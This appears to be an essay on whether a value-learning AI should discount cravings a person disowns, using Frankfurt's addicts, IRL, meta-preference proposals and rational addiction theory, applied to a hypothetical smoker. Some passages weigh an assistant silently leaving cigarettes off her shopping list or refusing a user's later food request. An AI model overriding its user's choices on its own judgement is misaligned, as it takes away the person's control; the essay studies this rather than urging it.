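# Should a value learner discount cravings a person disowns? Addiction and compulsion as test cases

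## The unwilling addict and the choice a value learner faces

A value learner is an AI system that estimates what a person wants from evidence, such as the person's choices and statements, and acts on that estimate rather than on a goal written down in advance. Daniel Dewey suggested the idea in 2011, according to the *value learning* entry on the forum LessWrong. He proposed that designers give an agent a pool of possible utility functions, which score outcomes by how desirable they are, and a probability for each, instead of one fixed utility function.

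A smoker can crave a cigarette and at the same moment wish the craving would go away for good. This is a disowned craving, one that a person has but wishes not to have or not to be moved by. Compulsions, repeated acts that a person feels driven to do, often to relieve anxiety and without enjoying them, raise a similar difficulty. A value learner that serves such a person has to determine how much the disowned craving counts. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) lists problems with using utility functions to model human values, and the first is the drug addict who wants the drug and also wants not to want it. Sotala points out that the standard notion of a preference covers only which option a person picks in given circumstances, and has no internal structure in which a conflict could appear.

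### From choices to wants

A value learner keeps its estimate in a reward model, which gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. Chatbot developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pieces of text and mark the one they prefer. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), the most common kind of reward model predicts the probability that a text is close to the ones people preferred. Developers then train the chatbot to produce text that scores well, so errors in the reward model carry over into the chatbot's behaviour.

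Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a rule that scores states and actions, from what a person does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define the IRL problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

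"Optimal" is a lot to assume of anybody, and researchers usually loosen it a little. Most IRL algorithms, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports, assume either optimal behaviour or one of two relaxed versions of it. The relaxation that matters here is Boltzmann rationality, also called the softmax choice rule, on which a person may take any of the available options but takes the valuable ones more often. For an option a, the rule is:

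P(a) = exp(β × v(a)) / [the sum of exp(β × v(b)) over every available option b]

Here v(a) is the option's value to the person and exp is the exponential function. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes β as modeling how rational the person is. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability of picking the best option approaches 1.

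Suppose a man drinks either tea or coffee each morning, and over a long period he chooses tea three times in four. With β set to 1, the rule fits his record only if tea is worth more to him than coffee by the natural logarithm of his odds of choosing tea, ln 3, or about 1.1. If he chose tea 19 times in 20, the gap would be ln 19, or about 2.9. Doubling β halves both gaps, because his choices determine only the product of β and the gap. The learner has to assume β or get it from another source.

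A learner can build up its estimate one choice at a time. Jeon and colleagues describe this as Bayesian inference. The learner starts with a probability for each candidate reward function, works out how likely the observed choice would be under each, and shifts its probabilities accordingly. Suppose there are two candidates, one that gives tea a reward 1 higher than coffee and one that does the reverse. The person chooses tea with probability 0.73 under the first and 0.27 under the second, so each cup of tea multiplies the odds on the first candidate by about 2.7, and each cup of coffee divides them by the same number. Three teas and one coffee move the learner from even odds to roughly 7 to 1 in favor of the first.

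The same arithmetic applies if the choice is between smoking and abstaining for an evening instead of between tea and coffee. With two options and any β above zero, the option with the higher value always has a probability above one half. So when someone smokes on most evenings, the rule can fit the record only by valuing smoking above abstaining, even if the person would rather not smoke. The more often the person smokes, the wider the gap in value becomes, and the rule treats the evenings without a cigarette as noise.

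Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, object to this with much the same case, a person who smokes every day, regrets smoking and wishes to quit. They argue that a model might predict this person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what the person values. In their view, people depart from their best option in systematic ways, while the usual models treat every departure as random error. In one of their examples, a simulated agent goes to a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model that does not allow for plans that reverse when temptation is close infers that the agent prefers donuts. Whether that inference is wrong depends on whether the agent's plans or its purchases are the better guide to what it wants, and people disagree about that for smoking too.

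The rule also depends on what else the person could have chosen, because it compares the chosen option with the alternatives. In IRL the learner isn't given those alternatives and has to assume them. Jeon and colleagues call this risky, since a learner that assumes the wrong alternatives may infer the wrong rewards. Smoking is evidence of a preference for smoking only if the person could have refrained. If a craving were literally irresistible, smoking would be the only option, the rule would give it a probability of 1 whatever its value, and the learner could infer nothing about that value from seeing the person smoke.

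### Frankfurt's three addicts

Irresistible cravings of this sort are a stock example in philosophy, largely because of Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt argues that persons differ from other creatures in the structure of their wills.

Frankfurt calls a desire to do or not to do something, such as to smoke or to finish a piece of work, a first-order desire. Many animals have first-order desires. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire, and Frankfurt thinks that only humans form them. He gives the example of a physician who treats narcotics addicts and wants to feel a desire for the drug so that he can understand his patients better. The physician does not want to take the drug, and he might sensibly make sure he could not take it even if the desire came.

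A second-order volition is a second-order desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will, meaning the desire that actually moves one to act. The physician has no such volition, since he wants to feel the desire but not to act on it. A man does have one if he wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. Frankfurt holds that having second-order volitions is essential to being a person, and he calls a creature without them a wanton. A wanton may reason very well about how to get what it wants, but it does not care which of its desires moves it. He counts all nonhuman animals with desires as wantons, along with very young children.

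Frankfurt illustrates this with narcotics addicts. He stipulates that they have the same physiological condition and that none can resist the drug, so they differ only in their attitudes.

The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He tries everything he can think of to overcome it, and fails every time. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he has a second-order volition that the desire to refrain should determine what he does.

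The wanton addict may feel the same conflicting desires, but he takes no side. He may go to some trouble to get the drug, yet he never considers whether he wants to be moved by his desire for it.

The willing addict is delighted with his condition. If his craving began to fade, he would take steps to renew it.

Frankfurt argues that the unwilling addict, by siding with the desire to refrain, makes that desire "more truly his own" and withdraws himself from the other. The addict can then meaningfully say that "a force other than his own" moves him to take the drug. People who quote that phrase often read more into it than Frankfurt meant. In the same passage he writes that "Both desires are his, to be sure", and that the addict does something he himself wants to do whether he takes the drug or refrains. Frankfurt calls the addict's way of talking "analytically puzzling" and uses the second-order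 volition to explain how it can make sense.

Frankfurt also requires little of second-order volitions. They need not express a moral view, and a person may form them capriciously and without serious thought, because they are evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. Someone whose second-order desires conflict may have no second-order volition. A person can also have desires of a third order or higher, with no theoretical limit, though Frankfurt thinks that a person who commits decisively to one desire settles the matter at every level. A value learner that consulted second-order volitions would have to handle cases where they are careless, missing or unresolved.

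A softmax learner that recorded only the drug-taking would give the three addicts the same reward function, since all three always take the drug. Their other behavior differs. The unwilling addict looks for ways to stop and the willing addict would look for ways to keep going, so a learner that also recorded this behavior would have evidence to tell the two apart. It would still need a rule for what to do with the difference.

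Frankfurt does not supply that rule, because he was writing about what it means to act freely. Teaching notes on the essay from Pomona College illustrate his starting point with an addicted smoker who wishes she had no desire to smoke. On one familiar view, a person acts freely if nothing prevents her from doing what she wants, so this smoker seems to count as free when she lights up. Frankfurt wanted to explain why that answer leaves something out. The later debate has stayed close to these concerns. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, values the two cases because they separate rival theories of moral responsibility: neither addict controls what he does, but only the willing addict's drug-taking expresses his self.

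Whether the craving should count towards the person's good is a further question, and the one that matters to a value learner. Frankfurt comes close to addressing it when he says that freedom of the will is worth having because a person who lacks it is frustrated and estranged from himself. That is a reason to think the unwilling addict is badly off, but the drug may still do him some good when he takes it, and Frankfurt allows that there are good things in life besides freedom. To conclude that satisfying a desire does the addict less good because it moves him against his will, we need an extra premise about what makes a person's life go well.

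### Mara

Mara is a hypothetical person who smokes on 8 of 10 evenings. Each morning she says she wishes she did not want cigarettes, and she has paid a non-refundable fee for a quitting programme. A value learner that does her weekly shopping has to decide whether to buy cigarettes.

Mara is not quite Frankfurt's unwilling addict, because she goes without smoking on two evenings in ten. She can abstain at least some of the time, so the learner cannot dismiss her smoking as something she could never have avoided. Her morning remark expresses a second-order desire to be rid of the craving. It does not strictly show a second-order volition, but the money she has spent on quitting makes it a fair guess that she also wants her desire to abstain to determine what she does.

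Mara's smoking and the fee are both choices, which IRL can handle, but her remark is harder to use. In the scheme that Jeon and colleagues propose, a learner can use a sentence once it has matched the sentence to courses of action. For example, "Do not go over the water" picks out the routes that stay on land. "I wish I did not want cigarettes" doesn't pick out any course of action. The learner could match it to evenings without smoking, but then it would just be more evidence about cigarettes, and the learner would lose the fact that Mara was talking about her craving. If the learner leaves the remark out, it has only her choices to go on, and most of those are to smoke.

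*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preference models in general have this problem. People's choices can reflect their values, but also impulse, social pressure or addiction, and a model that records only which option people prefer cannot tell these apart. The paper lists several repairs that others have proposed. Some welfare economists exclude choices people make under distorting conditions such as addiction. Other theorists correct preferences for bias or consult meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Edelman and colleagues object that all these repairs depend on a normative judgement from outside the preference data, for instance about which conditions count as distorting.

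The learner could treat Mara's craving in four ways. It could discount the craving because she disowns it, giving it less weight than her behaviour would suggest. It could count the craving in full, like any other want, and treat her choices as the best available record of what she wants on balance. It could set the disownment aside and correct for mistakes by estimating what she would choose if false beliefs, poor forecasts and immediate temptation did not distort her decisions. Or it could reject disownment as the test, because people disown harmless desires and embrace harmful ones, and judge the craving by another standard, such as what smoking does to her life.

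## The case for giving a disowned craving less weight

Mara smokes on 8 evenings out of 10, which is good evidence that her craving is strong. Discounting it requires a reason to think that its strength is a poor measure of how much a cigarette matters to her. Some philosophers offer one by distinguishing what a person wants from what she values. The economist David George reached a similar conclusion by asking which preferences people would rather have, and Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, turned the idea into rules that a value learner could follow.

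### Wanting something without valuing it

If freedom is doing what one wants, an addict seems to count as free. Like Frankfurt, the philosopher Gary Watson started from this problem, but he thought the familiar view of freedom could be saved. *Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) argues that "what one most wants" can mean either what a person desires most strongly or what the person values most. The addict gets the first but not the second.

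To value something, in this sense, is to think it good or worthwhile. Watson holds that thinking a thing good already involves some desire for it, so values can move people to act. Appetites and passions can too, but they arise and persist regardless of what the person judges to be good. He illustrates the contrast with decision theory, in which a decision-maker gives each outcome a starting value, works out how likely each action is to lead to each outcome, and picks the action with the highest expected total. In the picture he draws from Hume, reason is used to calculate the probabilities and totals but not to set the starting values. Watson broadly accepts a picture he draws from Plato, in which reason sets those values as well. An IRL system infers starting values from what a person does, so it cannot distinguish a value that comes from Mara's judgement from one that comes from her craving.

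A person may see no value in what she desires. One of Watson's examples is a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. He sees no benefit in the injury, not even a small one that other considerations outweigh. The same could be true of a lasting desire. Watson compares a man who chooses celibacy as the most fulfilling life for him with a man who believes that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. Only the first man thinks he loses something good by abstaining.

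More often, a person values what she desires, but less than the strength of the desire would suggest. She can then want it more strongly than something she values more.

Both cases can be represented by a craving weight, w, from 0 to 1. The learner multiplies the craving's strength by w before adding it to the person's other reasons. If Mara sees no value in cigarettes, w is 0. If she values them somewhat, w is the value she places on a cigarette divided by the strength of her craving. For example, a value of 1.5 and a craving of strength 3 give a w of 0.5.

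Watson thinks that, apart from passing impulses, people may rarely desire something they see no value in at all. Even a man who thinks his desires are evil would probably have to admit that indulging them would be pleasant, "and surely that is something". But Watson hesitates over this too, because anxiety can spoil the pleasure and it is not obvious that pleasure is good whatever its source. So his essay supports a partial discount better than a total one.

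He also allows that an unsatisfied desire can cause suffering and get in the way of a person's other aims, which gives her a reason to get rid of the desire. She can do that by satisfying it or by other means, such as the tranquillizers and cold showers he mentions. If Mara's craving matters only because it makes her uncomfortable, a nicotine patch that ended the discomfort would serve her as well as a cigarette. A learner that had recorded "cigarettes: 3" would miss this, because it would have assigned the value to cigarettes instead of to ending the discomfort.

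Appetites can still have value. People value eating partly because they get hungry, and most would think it a loss if hunger disappeared and they lived on tasteless capsules. Watson also mentions tobacco, since someone who has never craved it will find the habit incomprehensible. An appetite gets its standing from the person's judgement that it is good to have it and to indulge it. Frankfurt's willing addict would judge his craving that way, but Mara says she would be glad to lose hers, which suggests that she does not.

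The learner still has to infer what Mara values. Watson takes a person's values to be the principles and ends she would, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, put forward as defining a good life. He requires a cool moment because some desires colour a person's judgement while they last. Suppose Mara says on most evenings that a cigarette is worth it, but says every morning that it is not. On Watson's account, her evening remark is doubtful evidence of her values. The morning remark can also be doubted, because he thinks people can absorb attitudes from their upbringing that sound like values and produce guilt but do not reflect their own judgement.

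Some empirical evidence suggests that addictive desires are independent of judgement. Holton and Berridge (2014), reviewing the brain science of addiction, conclude that the desire for the drug becomes insulated from factors that would normally undermine it. If so, the learner can infer less about a person's judgement from a strong craving than from an equally strong desire for, say, a holiday.

The philosopher David Lewis defined valuing in a way that a learner could apply more directly. Lewis (1989), in *Dispositional theories of value*, proposes that something is a value exactly when we would tend to value it "under ideal conditions", and that to value something is to desire to desire it. An addict may desire his high but desire not to desire it, in which case he does not value it. On this definition, Mara's wish that she did not want cigarettes comes close to a report that she does not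 value them.

Lewis describes his theory as one that reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology. A value learner could therefore, in principle, find out what Mara values by studying her attitudes, without a separate theory of what is good. The phrase "under ideal conditions" makes this harder, because the learner has to use what Mara says in everyday life to estimate what she would desire to desire in circumstances she may never be in.

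### Preferences a person would rather not have

According to Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, economists who judge policies usually take each person's preferences as given and treat them as that person's own standard of value. By that standard, if Mara prefers smoking, smoking is good for her.

George (1984), in *Meta-Preferences*, challenges the convention while keeping much of standard economics. He retains the usual definition, on which a person prefers one thing to another if she chooses it when she could have either. He adds that people also have preferences about their preferences. Mara chooses cigarettes over abstaining, but if she could, she would also choose not to want them.

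George (2001) argues in *Preference Pollution* that the standard definition of economic efficiency can show that markets ignore people's desires about their desires. *Unpreferred Preferences*, his article from the same year, traces the problem to property rights. It argues that because people have no recognized property right in their own preferences, markets too often change those preferences in ways that people themselves judge to be worse.

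Suppose an advertising campaign strengthens Mara's craving and earns the tobacco company £20 from her, but she would have paid £50 to prevent this. Both would have been better off if she could have paid the company £30 to leave her tastes alone, so the result is inefficient by economists' own standard. She never gets to make that bargain, because the company does not need her permission to change what she wants. A factory that can blacken a neighbour's washing without paying for the damage is in much the same position. The argument does not depend on anyone else's opinion of smoking, since the £50 is Mara's own valuation.

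Many economists who write about self-control use a different model, in which a present self restricts a future self. George (1998), in *Coping Rationally with Unpreferred Preferences*, objects that this model justifies siding with the present self only when the future self's ability to act rationally is clearly impaired. If evening Mara is as rational as morning Mara, the model gives no reason to side with either. Preferences about preferences avoid this problem, because one person can want the cigarette and want not to want it at the same moment.

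Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe the same difficulty for AI in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. They argue that techniques built on a single, unchanging reward function leave it unclear which request has authority. Under George's approach, it also matters whether Alice still wishes, while ordering, that she did not want the food, which the timing of the requests cannot show. If she does, the later request conflicts with her own attitude to it. If she has changed her mind and is happy about it, disownment gives the assistant no reason to refuse.

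George claims that ruling out some future choices leaves a person better off if doing so changes her preferences in a way she prefers. A learner that left cigarettes off Mara's shopping list would meet this condition if her craving faded as a result. If the craving stayed just as strong, George's argument would not show that she was better off.

### Armstrong's two proposals

Armstrong's post *Learning (meta-)preferences*, which set out his first proposal, lists human failings that do not fit a model of true preferences plus random error, such as procrastination, unwanted prejudice and addiction. Addicts may say or show that they want to stay addicted, though they might have said or shown the opposite had they never started.

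One method the post criticises is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a version of IRL in which an AI and a person work towards the person's goals, which only the person knows. The method assumes that the person knows the true reward function and tries to maximise it. That assumption fails when people say one thing and do another, and Armstrong finds nothing in the design that would favour either their words or their actions.

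His solution is to have the AI model people's meta-preferences, including their preferences about how they make decisions. The learner infers preferences from the person's choices, then corrects them with a bias term. *Learning (meta-)preferences* counts something as a bias only if the person, at some level, endorses calling it one. Mara endorses treating her craving as something she would rather be without, so the learner may correct for it. The learner would have no grounds to correct for the craving of Frankfurt's willing addict, however harmful his drug.

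This partly answers the objection by Edelman and colleagues that every such repair depends on a normative judgement from outside the preference data, because Mara herself decides what counts as distortion in her case, though the designer still decides that her verdict should prevail.

*Learning (meta-)preferences* gives higher-order preferences precedence over all lower ones when they conflict. Most people would agree that adding an option they do not choose should not change which of the others they pick. In Armstrong's example, a polite dinner guest breaks this rule by always taking the second-largest slice of cake, so adding a larger slice changes which one the guest takes. This is not irrational, and a third-level preference can endorse the politeness over the rule.

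Armstrong treated the precedence rule as a simplification. He wrote that one might want to weigh preferences against meta-preferences, since wanting to stop procrastinating is good unless it damages the imagination. He did not see how such a weighting would work. He also worried that an AI could influence which meta-preferences people endorse by choosing its questions. As one safeguard, he suggested using data that the AI could not have affected, such as the person's behaviour over the past year.

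Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had argued that behaviour alone cannot establish a person's preferences, so in a 2019 research agenda Armstrong proposed inferring them from people's mental models. The basic unit is a comparison a person makes in thought between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Each comparison is weighted by how intensely the person feels it. The learner groups similar comparisons, puts them on a common scale and adds them up. Meta-preferences then raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern.

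Under the second scheme, a meta-preference does not override a lower-order preference just because it is higher-order. In Armstrong's example, a vague desire to live up to some formal standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person. The agenda also allows for preferences about the procedure, such as a philosopher's view that higher-order preferences deserve extra weight. Mara could therefore, in principle, have a say in how much her morning wish counts against her evening craving.

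### What the weights do to Mara's shopping list

Suppose Mara's craving has a strength of 3 on a typical evening, and her other reasons, as she feels them at that moment, have a strength of 2 against smoking. If the learner takes both at face value, smoking comes out ahead by 1. This fits her record, because the softmax rule gives smoking a probability of 0.8 when the gap is 1 and β is about 1.4. If the learner multiplies the craving by a weight w, smoking comes out ahead only if 3w > 2, which means w is above two-thirds.

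| Treatment of the craving | w | Weighted craving | Balance (3w − 2) | Learner's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 1 | 3 | +1 | Buys cigarettes |
| Weak disowning | 0.8 | 2.4 | +0.4 | Buys cigarettes |
| Strong disowning | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | Leaves them off |
| Veto | 0 | 0 | −2 | Leaves them off |

The veto is Armstrong's precedence rule applied to this case, and the two middle rows follow the spirit of his later agenda. The figures 0.5 and 0.8 are illustrative. If Mara is only mildly embarrassed about smoking, the learner keeps buying cigarettes, and if she badly wants to be free of the craving, it stops. Under the veto, her embarrassment would be enough to stop the purchases, because any disowning sets w to 0. This seems a poor fit for the way people talk, since someone who says she wishes she didn't love crisps so much rarely means that her love of crisps should count for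 nothing.

A graded weight can protect Mara less as her addiction gets worse. If w stays at 0.5 while the craving grows from 3 to 5, the weighted craving rises to 2.5. That exceeds 2, so the learner starts buying cigarettes again, although Mara disowns the craving as firmly as ever. Treating w as the ratio of value to desire, as Watson's distinction suggests, removes this problem. If the cigarette is worth 1.5 to her and the craving rises to 5, then w falls to 0.3 and the balance stays at −0.5. But then the learner has to know what the cigarette is worth to her, and how firmly she disowns the craving is at best indirect evidence of that.

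The learner also needs more than her choices to apply any partial discount. A craving of strength 6 against an opposing preference of strength 5 would produce the same gap of 1, and so the same 8 evenings out of 10, as strengths of 3 and 2. But if the craving had a weight of 0.8, the balance would be −0.2 instead of +0.4, and the learner would leave the cigarettes off the list. A record of how often she smokes can't distinguish the two cases, so the learner would need another measure of the craving's strength, such as what she says about it.

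The 2 may be wrong too. It measures how strongly she feels her other reasons while she craves a cigarette, and the craving may distort her judgement so that she feels them less than she should. If they were worth 4 to her in the morning, abstaining would win by 1 even with the craving at full weight. This correction is part of the rival answer, in which the learner looks for mistakes and ignores whether she disowns the craving.

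### Why should the higher level speak for the person?

Watson, an early critic of the idea that higher-order desires have special authority, asks whether someone could be a wanton, in Frankfurt's sense, about her second-order volitions, and not care which of them wins. Second-order volitions are desires too, so bringing them into a conflict only adds more desires to it. That doesn't explain why Mara's wish to be rid of the craving represents her better than the craving does. If a third-order desire must back the second-order one, the same question arises about the third.

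Watson finds Frankfurt's appeal to decisive commitment arbitrary, because calling a commitment decisive only means refusing to go up another level. The objection applies with some force to *Learning (meta-)preferences*, where Armstrong assumes at most four levels, noting that arbitrarily many might not converge. Suppose Mara came to think her wish to quit was priggish and wanted to be rid of that wish too. The precedence rule would then restore her craving to full weight, and a further change of heart one level up would take that weight away again.

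Defenders of the discounting view can best reply by dropping the idea that a desire's level in the hierarchy matters. Watson argues that people usually begin by asking what is worth doing, not which of their desires they want to be moved by. If Mara judges that a clear head tomorrow is worth more than a cigarette tonight, her judgement is first-order because it is about those options rather than her desires. Her reasons for abstaining are also reasons for wanting the desire to abstain to win, so her wish that the craving would not move her follows from that judgement. This second-order wish is then useful evidence of what she values, and no higher-order desire has to endorse it.

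But what gives her judgement authority? Watson replies that a person can reject some of her values only from the standpoint of others she keeps. If she gave up all of them at once, she would have no standpoint left. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that if these values really are rational, we should be able to give persuasive reasons for holding them and for ranking them above desire. Otherwise, it argues, the regress has only moved from desires to values.

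This objection seems sound against any claim that values are a final authority. But a value learner needs only a reason to side with one of Mara's attitudes over another in a particular case. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon notes that desires may be truly part of us because of their role in our lives or their relation to our other desires. By that criterion, the learner could check whether Mara's disowning fits the rest of what she does. She repeats it every morning, she has paid for a quitting programme, and she goes without on some evenings. An attitude with this much support deserves more influence than a remark she made once after reading a health leaflet. The criterion supports graded weights better than a veto, and it can count in favour of a desire that the person disowns.

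Carroll and colleagues model a person as having several possible reward functions and call a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best under all of them. In their example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Before he believes them, he wants the AI never to show them to him, and afterwards he wants it always to do so. Most readers will side with the earlier Bob, but Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with identical mathematics can reverse that intuition. The right objective may therefore not be identifiable from the mathematics alone. The same would be true of a learner with one reward function for Mara's craving and another for her disowning of it.

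Even if the wish does speak for Mara, it may have no bearing on whether she should smoke tonight. *Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality* (2011) rejects both of Armstrong's proposals, that second-order preferences trump first-order ones and that they add weight to the other side. On its account, a second-order preference bears on an action only insofar as the action helps to change or maintain a first-order preference. Mara's wish is therefore a reason to join the quitting programme, which might change what she wants, but is not in itself a reason to skip a cigarette. This agrees with Watson's remark that an unwanted desire gives a reason to be rid of it, and with the condition George attached to ruling out future choices.

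Defenders of discounting can accept all of this and keep much of their conclusion if smoking feeds the craving. If each packet helps to keep Mara addicted, then buying one helps maintain a preference she does not want, and her wish counts against it. The learner would represent this as a penalty on buying cigarettes instead of a multiplier on the craving. With the craving at its full strength of 3, a penalty of 1.5 gives 3 − 2 − 1.5 = −0.5, the same balance as a w of 0.5. The penalty would not apply to a cigarette that made no difference to the addiction, whereas a multiplier would. Which is right for Mara depends partly on how much one more packet does to sustain the craving, which the learner cannot infer from her remark or her fee.

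### Can a rational person dislike her own preferences?

A further objection is to the description of the addict that the discounting view starts from. In "Preference among Preferences" (The Journal of Philosophy, 1974), the philosopher and decision theorist Richard Jeffrey modelled Frankfurt's unwilling addict with two rankings. On this model, Mara ranks smoking above abstaining, but she ranks preferring to abstain above preferring to smoke, so she has a preference for smoking that she would prefer not to have.

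A 2018 article in the philosophy journal Noûs argues that this model is inadequate. From assumptions it calls plausible, it derives that a minimally rational agent must prefer the first-order preferences she actually has. If that is right, an unwilling addict of Jeffrey's kind is not even minimally rational. It would then be awkward for a value learner to give her second-order preference authority over her first-order one, because the two don't make sense together.

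Suppose, for example, that Mara's preferences matter to her only through what they lead her to do, and that an evening of smoking is worth 3 to her and an evening of abstaining 2. With her present preference she smokes 8 evenings in 10, for an average of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8 per evening. If she preferred to abstain and smoked only 2 evenings in 10, the average would be 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. By her own values, she is better off preferring to smoke.

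She could still prefer to lose the craving if it were unpleasant in itself. Subtracting 1 for the discomfort gives her present preference a score of 1.8, which is less than 2.2. That explains her wish, but the value of the cigarette is still 3 against 2. On this reading she has a reason to look for a cure, but not to want her craving discounted in the meantime.

A defender of the discounting view can reply that 3 and 2 measure how strongly Mara feels pulled, not what she prefers. If she values the cigarette at 1.5 and her other reasons at 2, then in the sense that matters she prefers to abstain, and she also prefers to have that preference. This is consistent with the conclusion of the Noûs argument, but she is still an unwilling addict because what moves her conflicts with what she prefers. The article does not deny that there are unwilling addicts, and it ends with two other ways of thinking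 about them. Its argument is a bigger problem for George, who defines a preference by what a person chooses and so cannot easily say that Mara's smoking fails to express one.

In *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, Ji (2025) gives a newer formal economic account of preferences about preferences, which assumes that people value the act of choosing as well as what they end up with. Someone prefers "preferring x to y" if she values willingly giving up y for x more than willingly giving up x for y. Mara fits this description if she would think better of herself for giving up a cigarette for a clear morning than for doing the reverse. The calculation above counts only smoking and abstaining, so it would leave out the value of the choosing itself.

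If Mara values willingly turning a cigarette down, a learner that leaves cigarettes off her shopping list without telling her may give her a smoke-free evening but not the chance to refuse, which is the part she cares about. It might do better to ask her in the morning whether she wants them on the list.

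## The case for counting the craving in full: rational addiction

Mara's wish to be rid of her craving may not count against her smoking at all. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, the economists Becker and Murphy (1988) argue that addictions, even strong ones, usually result from looking ahead and choosing consistently. They call a person rational, in a narrow sense, if she plans to get as much utility as possible over time, judged by preferences that stay the same while she carries out the plan. She may still be imprudent or unhappy. If Mara is rational in this sense, a value learner should give her craving its full weight, w = 1, because her choice to smoke already takes into account everything that makes her wish the craving away.

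### The stock of past smoking

The model has two goods, cigarettes and everything else. A person's utility at time t is:

u(t) = u[y(t), c(t), S(t)]

Here c is how much she smokes, y is how much she consumes of everything else, and S is a stock that stands for the lasting physical and mental effects of her past smoking. The stock changes at this rate:

S′(t) = c(t) − δS(t) − h[D(t)]

Smoking adds to the stock, and a fraction δ of the stock wears off in each period. D is the money a smoker spends to shrink the stock faster, which would include the cost of Mara's quitting programme, and h is how much that spending achieves. If D is zero and she smokes 10 packets and loses a fifth of the stock in each period, her stock settles at 50, because a fifth of 50 is the 10 she adds.

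She chooses a path for her smoking that makes her total utility over her life as large as possible, given what she can afford and counting later moments for less at a discount rate σ. On the best path, one more cigarette is always worth exactly what it costs her:

value of one more cigarette now = shop price + value of the later harm it does through S

Becker and Murphy call the right-hand side the full price. The later harm includes lost earnings as well as lost enjoyment. For a beneficial habit such as jogging, the stock brings benefits later, so the full price is lower than the market price.

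Mara's numbers fit this account if the 2 weighed against her craving is the full price of a cigarette, say 0.5 for the money and 1.5 for the later harm. She smokes because the cigarette is worth 3 to her, which is more than its full price.

### When smoking leads to more smoking

Becker and Murphy count a person as potentially addicted to something if consuming more of it now leads her to consume more of it later. A larger stock of past consumption makes the next cigarette more valuable, but it also raises the cigarette's full price, which includes future harm. The full price rises because each addition to a large stock does more damage than the same addition to a small one.

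To find out which effect wins, they approximate utility with a quadratic function near a steady state, which is a level of smoking that keeps the stock constant. They assume a very long life, an interest rate equal to σ and no spending on D. Let g be the amount by which one more unit of stock raises the value of a cigarette, and q the amount by which it raises the damage done by the next unit. Choose units of utility so that the value of a cigarette falls by 1 for each extra one smoked in the same period. The best path for the stock then satisfies:

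S″ − σS′ − B(S − S\*) = 0, where B = δ(σ + δ) + q − (σ + 2δ)g

S\* is the steady-state stock, and S″ is the rate at which S′ changes. If the gap between S and S\* grows at a constant rate λ (or shrinks, when λ is negative), the equation requires λ² − σλ − B = 0. Becker and Murphy rule out the larger solution, because the gap would then grow too fast for the plan to be the best one. The smaller solution is:

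λ = [σ − √(σ² + 4B)] / 2

Without spending on D, smoking equals S′ + δS, so each extra unit of stock changes smoking by δ + λ. This is positive when λ is greater than −δ, which simplifies to:

(σ + 2δ)g > q

This is the condition for potential addiction. Past smoking must make present smoking more valuable, so g must be positive, and large enough to outweigh the growing damage. A higher σ or δ makes the condition easier to meet, because an impatient person gives less weight to later harm and a stock that wears off quickly does less later harm. Addiction therefore depends on both the person and the good, so the same cigarettes can be addictive for one person and not for another.

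### Tipping points and cold turkey

The sign of B determines what happens after a small disturbance. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose σ = 0.6, δ = 0.2 and q = 0.3, so that σ + 2δ = 1.

| g | Potentially addictive (g > 0.3)? | B | After a small rise in the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | No | 0.26 | She smokes less, and the stock returns to S\* |
| 0.4 | Yes | 0.06 | She smokes more for a while, but the stock still returns to S\* |
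| 0.5 | Yes | −0.04 | She smokes more, and the stock keeps growing |

In the last row the steady state is unstable. If S\* is 50, a smoker with a stock of exactly 50 smokes 10 packets per period and stays there. At a stock of 55 she smokes about 11.4 while only 11 wears off, so her stock grows and she smokes more. At 45 she smokes about 8.6 while 9 wears off, so her stock shrinks and she drifts towards giving up. Two people with almost the same history can therefore end up one a heavy smoker and the other a non-smoker. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why few people smoke only a little, while alcohol use, which they think is not addictive for many people, is spread more evenly.

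When g is larger still, moderate smoking is no longer a sensible plan. A cigarette today is worth more to someone who will smoke heavily next month, because they will use the habit it builds, and less to someone who will have quit by then. In Becker and Murphy's example, smoking can range from nothing to a fixed maximum. At a critical stock, three plans satisfy the usual conditions for a best choice: not smoking, smoking the maximum, and smoking just enough to keep the stock level. Only the first two maximize lifetime utility. The best plan is to stop completely just below the critical stock and to smoke heavily just above it, so a small price rise can make a heavy smoker quit at once.

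Rational addiction theory explains quitting "cold turkey" as the smoker accepting a large short-term loss for a larger long-term gain, without assuming that her will is weak. But people with weak wills may also quit abruptly if they know that one cigarette will lead to ten, so the pattern is poor evidence for either explanation.

To explain binges, Becker and Murphy add the assumption that an overeater has two stocks, a fast-fading one that makes eating more attractive and a slow-fading one, body weight, that makes it less attractive. Eating then rises and falls in cycles as part of a single consistent plan. The explanation is ingenious, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a theorist can add another stock to explain behaviour that doesn't fit instead of rejecting the theory.

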